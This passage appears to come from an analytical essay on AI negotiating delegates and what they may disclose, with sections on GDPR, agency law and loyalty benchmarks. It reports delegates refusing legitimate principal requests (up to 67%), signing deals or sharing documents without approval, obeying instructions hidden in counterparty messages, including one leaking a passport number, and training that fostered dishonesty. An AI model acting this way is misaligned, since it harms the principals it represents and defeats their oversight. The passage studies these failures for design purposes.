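| Rule | Cooperative | Engineer | Tenant | Campaign group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality by default | Asks for free-range eggs, gives no ranking | Turns down weapons work, gives no reason | Gives times only | Stays silent |
| Better deal | Says hens rank above price | Raises weapons if the job might involve them, perhaps after an offer | Gives times, and the reason if it would help | Stays silent |
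| Norms of the setting | States a welfare standard | Says which projects are ruled out | Gives times only | Probably stays silent |
| Fair claim | States which eggs it will accept | Says so before signing, if the job might involve weapons | Gives times only | Discloses the plan or withdraws |
| Signed mandate | As the members chose | As the engineer chose | As the tenant chose | Stays silent if told to |

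The rules differ least in the tenant's case. They all allow the delegate to give suitable times, and most have it withhold the reason, although the times may reveal it anyway. In the cooperative's case, the choice is between protecting a secret and making a better contract, so the members lose something either way.

The main question in the engineer's case is when to disclose. Disclosing early may lose the engineer an interview, while disclosing late may waste the employer's time or leave it with an employee who refuses the work. Disclosing after an offer but before anyone signs would satisfy most of the rules, though an employer might reasonably prefer to know sooner.

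The campaign group is the only case in which one rule requires the delegate to defeat its principal's purpose. People's reactions to this case may depend on their view of the group. Those who think barn farming is cruel may want the delegate to keep quiet, but a rule that allowed silence here would also have to protect someone who buys the building next to a mosque or an abortion clinic to drive it out.

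### European law on data about beliefs

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, limits all of these rules when a delegate handles information about a person. Article 9 bans the processing of data that reveal religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, health and several other matters, unless an exception applies. The most relevant one for a delegate is explicit consent. Companies may process ordinary personal data when they need it to carry out a contract with the person concerned, but Article 9 contains no such general exception. A provider therefore cannot assume that it may process data about a tenant's religion just because the tenant signed up for the service.

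The regulation protects people rather than organisations, so the cooperative's weight on hen welfare is not personal data, but a message naming the members who object to barn farming would contain personal data. It is less certain whether such an objection counts as a philosophical belief. A British employment tribunal decided in 2020 that ethical veganism does under discrimination law, but many people who care about hens hold much looser views.

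A 2022 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice (case C-184/20) matters most for leakage. Lithuania required the heads of some publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and its ethics commission published the declarations online. The declarations could include the name of a spouse or partner, from which a reader might work out someone's sexual orientation. The Court held that publishing data that can reveal a sensitive fact through comparison or deduction counts as processing sensitive data. By that reasoning, a tenant's refusal of Saturday visits could be data about religion even if no one mentions religion.

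Two later rulings extended the idea. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the Court held that the ban applies even if the revealed information is wrong or the company was not looking for it. In 2024 it held that orders for medicines from an online pharmacy are health data even if it is only probable that the customer will take them.

None of these cases involved an AI delegate, and the Court has not said how probable an inference must be. The tenant's Sabbath request, which makes the landlord 95% sure, seems likely to count. A request for visits from Monday to Thursday, which leaves the estimate at 6%, probably should not count, because otherwise almost every request would be sensitive. It is also unclear who is responsible for an inference that a landlord's agent makes but never states or writes down. The GDPR's exemption for people's purely personal or household activities may cover the tenant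 but would not cover the company that runs the delegate. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed an exception for sensitive data that remain in AI systems despite efforts to keep them out. This exception would be a poor fit for a delegate whose principal deliberately told it about the Sabbath.

### Whether agency law covers AI delegates

American law generally treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, so an AI delegate is probably not an agent in the legal sense and owes no duties itself. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, add that agency law assumes one principal and one agent. But several companies may shape a delegate's behavior by training the model, hosting it and building the product around it, and the user usually has no contract with most of them. The delegate also has no money or reputation to lose, so the threat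 of a lawsuit cannot deter it.

Kolt (2026) finds agency law useful for identifying problems such as divided loyalty and unequal information, but doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that act so fast and are so hard to interpret. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, have similar doubts and would use the law as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet rather than apply it directly. They argue that developers should train models on the duties of loyalty and the avoidance of conflicts of interest, which they find missing from current methods. Under this approach, a company could adopt section 8.05 as a design requirement without waiting for a court to decide whether the section binds the company.

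The law has not settled who is liable when a delegate reveals too much. Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* lists as candidates the organisation that deploys the agent, the company that provides the model and the person who wrote its instructions. The law is also unclear when one company supplies the delegates on both sides. Under section 8.06 of the Restatement, a human agent who acts for two principals in the same deal must tell both, but it is uncertain whether two copies of one model count as one agent. Even so, the cooperative would surely want to know if the supplier's delegate came from the same company as its own.

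### Testing delegates for loyalty

Two benchmarks test some of these duties. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* introduced PrincipalBench in June 2026, with 75 scenarios in which a delegate has private facts and faces a counterparty that probes and flatters it. The delegate fails if it gives way under pressure, states or hints at a secret, or puts one into a document it drafts. In a used-car sale, for example, a remark that the seller "seems pretty motivated" counts as a failure even though it names no figure. In some scenarios, the delegate instead fails by refusing a reasonable request from its own principal.

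The researchers tested 13 models on 36 of the scenarios, using three sets of instructions. The first contained nothing about loyalty. The second contained seven rules, such as treating the counterparty as an unverified stranger and refusing requests in general terms, since "I can't share their medical history" reveals that there is one. The third added a tag to each message showing whether it came from the principal or someone else. The table gives the failure rates for five models.

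| Model | No loyalty rules | Seven rules | Rules and tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 11% | 9% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25% | 12% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet | 19% | 22% | 17% |
| GPT-5 | 63% | 71% | 71% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 72% | 79% | 59% |

Nine of the 13 models failed less than 20% of the time on average, and three failed more than half the time. Those three leaked secrets in only 3% of conversations but refused legitimate requests in 67%. The nine leaked secrets in 12% and refused legitimate requests in 14%. A test that counted only leaks would have ranked the three least useful models as the safest.

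The seven rules did less than the paper's summary suggests. They halved Qwen3-32B's failures, but Claude Sonnet did about as well without them, and the models that already refused too much got worse. With the rules, delegates sometimes mistook their own principal for the counterparty. In a separate set of 12 conversations designed to provoke this mistake, the tag reduced it from nine to three. Training smaller models also failed to produce one that both leaked little and rarely refused. The paper concludes that the trade-off is structural, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a few training methods and models that have since been replaced. The counterparties in the tests were also language models, not people. The paper's first author works for Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate bills by phone.

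A related trade-off appeared in a commercial model. The paper quotes Anthropic's report that training Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and resistance to hostile agents had contributed to dishonesty. Anthropic dropped that training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating. A company that trains delegates to protect moral priorities would need to check that the delegates had not learned to lie about those priorities.

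Liu's SovereignNegotiation-Bench checks five duties from agency law: loyalty, obedience, confidentiality, candor and diligence. Its main score, *faithful success*, requires a deal within the mandate if one is possible and no deal otherwise. It also requires that the delegate not breach loyalty, obedience or confidentiality. Because the counterparty follows fixed rules, Liu could also test simple programs to see which behavior scores well.

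| Delegate | Faithful success | Talks that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Careful program | 92% | 82% |
| Best language model (Gemma-4-26B-A4B) | 75% | 82% |
| Program that concedes 10% at a time and shares no evidence | 15% | 10% |
| Weakest language model (Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B) | 6% | 44% |
| Program that accepts the first offer | 0% | 100% |

The careful program did well partly because it shared harmless evidence, such as a receipt, and appealed to someone more senior when the other side refused to compromise. The program that conceded in small steps did neither and usually failed, so disclosing nothing does not work in this benchmark.

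Across the 17 language models, 48% of agreements involved a breach of loyalty, obedience or confidentiality. Even the best model committed a breach in 18% of its agreements. A principal who saw only the signed contract would not know that a breach had occurred. The most effective pressure was an instruction hidden in the counterparty's message, which delegates followed in 5% to 57% of cases, depending on the model. One delegate handed over a customer's passport number and home address because it was told in a message that a compliance check required them.

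Liu tried three remedies on one model, Qwen3.5-9B. A checklist of duties made no significant difference. Code that blocked unauthorized agreements worked for that purpose but did nothing to prevent disclosures, because it did not check the messages. The seven rules from PrincipalBench reduced breaches, but the share of talks that ended in a deal fell from 59% to 26%, and faithful success fell by seven percentage points.

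Both benchmarks mostly test whether a delegate keeps information confidential and obeys its mandate. Neither tests whether it discloses what the counterparty has a fair claim to know, so a delegate that hid the planned protest from the farm's owners would pass.

### What Anthropic has asked lawyers

Anthropic has consulted law firms about how lawyers pursue a client's interests while respecting a fair outcome, the Financial Times reported in October 2026. According to 凤凰网's summary of that report, *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), the company is working on "negotiation norms" for models that face other models with conflicting goals. It is also considering how often a delegate should check with its user and how suspicious it should be of the other side's agent without becoming paranoid.

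The company has also explored having the user sign a document that confirms the delegate's task and the rules it must follow. Colliander compares this to a power of attorney. The reports rest on unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment. Neither summary mentions moral priorities or what the document would say about disclosure.

A signature would help most with authority. The supplier could check that the delegate may sign a two-year contract, and the cooperative could show later that it had not agreed to three. A signature would help less with confidentiality, because it proves that the principal gave instructions but not that the delegate understood them. Colliander reports that Anthropic's researchers have suggested certifying agents, much as brokers must pass licensing exams, and testing whether an agent has understood its client. For moral priorities, such a test could be simple.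 Before the talks begin, the delegate could tell the tenant what it would say if the landlord asked about Saturdays, and the tenant could correct it.

### Who sets the defaults

Most principals will leave most items blank and get the default set by the company that supplies the delegate, sometimes within limits set by the platform. That default can affect which deals the delegate accepts as well as what it discloses. 凤凰网 notes that in Anthropic's book-trading experiment, some of the more cooperative agents deliberately accepted books their principals liked less so that everyone would get one. That default is pleasant among colleagues, but someone paying a delegate to negotiate a salary might want to be asked before it makes a similar concession.

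A provider that earns a fee on each completed deal gains when its delegates reveal whatever will close one. Cheong and colleagues also warn that a provider may favor commercial partners or use what it learns about its customers for other purposes. But only a provider can make all its delegates decline the same questions, so that a refusal doesn't reveal anything about the person a delegate represents.

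This is a reason for providers to set a common default and for the law to set a minimum. Article 25 of the GDPR already requires companies to process by default only the personal data necessary for each purpose. A delegate that books repairs needs to know when the tenant is available, but usually not why.

### Consent to leakage that nobody can foresee

It is much harder for a principal to consent to whatever an observer might infer from a year of offers than to the disclosure of a single sentence. Under Section 8.06 of the Restatement, a principal's consent counts only if the agent has disclosed the material facts it knows or should know, and only for a specific act or a type of act that one could reasonably expect. The GDPR also requires consent to be specific and informed. A box marked "I accept that others may learn things about me" would probably meet neither standard.

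A language model cannot reliably predict by introspection what its own behavior will reveal. But the provider can measure this, for example by having the model negotiate for pairs of principals who differ in only one moral priority, and present the result as a choice. The provider could tell the tenant that asking for no Saturday visits will make most landlords almost certain of the reason, while asking for weekday visits will avoid this but rule out Sunday repairs. The tenant can then choose between the estimated consequences without having to predict what landlords will infer.

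Such consent should be limited, for example by naming the secret, the observers and the period, so that permission to reveal something to one landlord does not extend to everyone the platform deals with. It should also lapse when the estimate becomes outdated, because a better model may extract more from the same log. The GDPR lets people withdraw consent at any time, which stops further processing but cannot change what the landlord already believes.

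A principal also cannot always consent for everyone affected. The tenant's access times may reveal a partner's religion too, just as the Lithuanian declarations exposed people who had never held public office. A vote by the cooperative's members can authorize the delegate to say that the cooperative puts hens before price, but it is a weak basis for revealing an individual member's beliefs.

### When the delegate should stop and ask

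The delegate can leave some decisions until they come up. Let *G* be what the principal gains from a disclosure it would approve of, *L* what it loses from one it would object to, *q* the chance that it would object, and *c* the cost of asking. Compared with staying silent, the three options are worth

disclose at once: (1 − *q*)*G* − *qL*,
ask first: (1 − *q*)*G* − *c*,
stay silent: 0.

Asking the members first is better than disclosing at once when *qL* is greater than *c*, and better than staying silent when (1 − *q*)*G* is greater than *c*. Suppose that revealing the cooperative's order of priorities would raise its score by 0.2 (*G*), that there is a 10% chance the members would object (*q*), and that an unwanted disclosure would lower the score by 0.3 (*L*). If sending the members a quick message lowers the score by 0.01 (*c*), asking raises the expected score by 0.17 and disclosing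 at once raises it by 0.15. If the supplier's offer is about to expire and asking would lower the score by 0.05, the delegate should disclose without asking.

The answer changes if the secret is the tenant's religion and the tenant would consider exposure five times worse than losing the whole deal. *L* is then 5, and with the same cost of 0.01, the delegate should ask whenever the chance of an objection exceeds 0.2%. It should also ask when the mandate contradicts itself, when a new observer joins the talks, or when it learns something the principal could not have had in mind. For example, if a firm that advertised civilian work turns out to be building missile parts, the delegate should tell the engineer before saying anything more.

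In Liu's scenarios, current delegates signed a deal or shared a protected document without the required approval in 2% to 23% of episodes. When a principal tightened its limit partway through the talks, 13% of the later agreements met the old limit but not the new one. Cheong and colleagues describe an agent that recognized it should consult its owner before obeying a stranger's request, but obeyed without asking. Ordinary code that holds back any message about a belief until the principal approves it would be more dependable than the model's judgment, although the code would still have to recognize such messages.

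Asking too often also causes problems. People who receive twenty requests a day will start approving them without reading, and the delay while the delegate waits for an answer can give the other side a clue. If the tenant's delegate answers most questions within a second but takes an hour when the landlord asks about Saturdays, the landlord may guess why. The delegate could avoid this by settling likely questions with the tenant before the talks begin, or by replying to all messages at fixed times.
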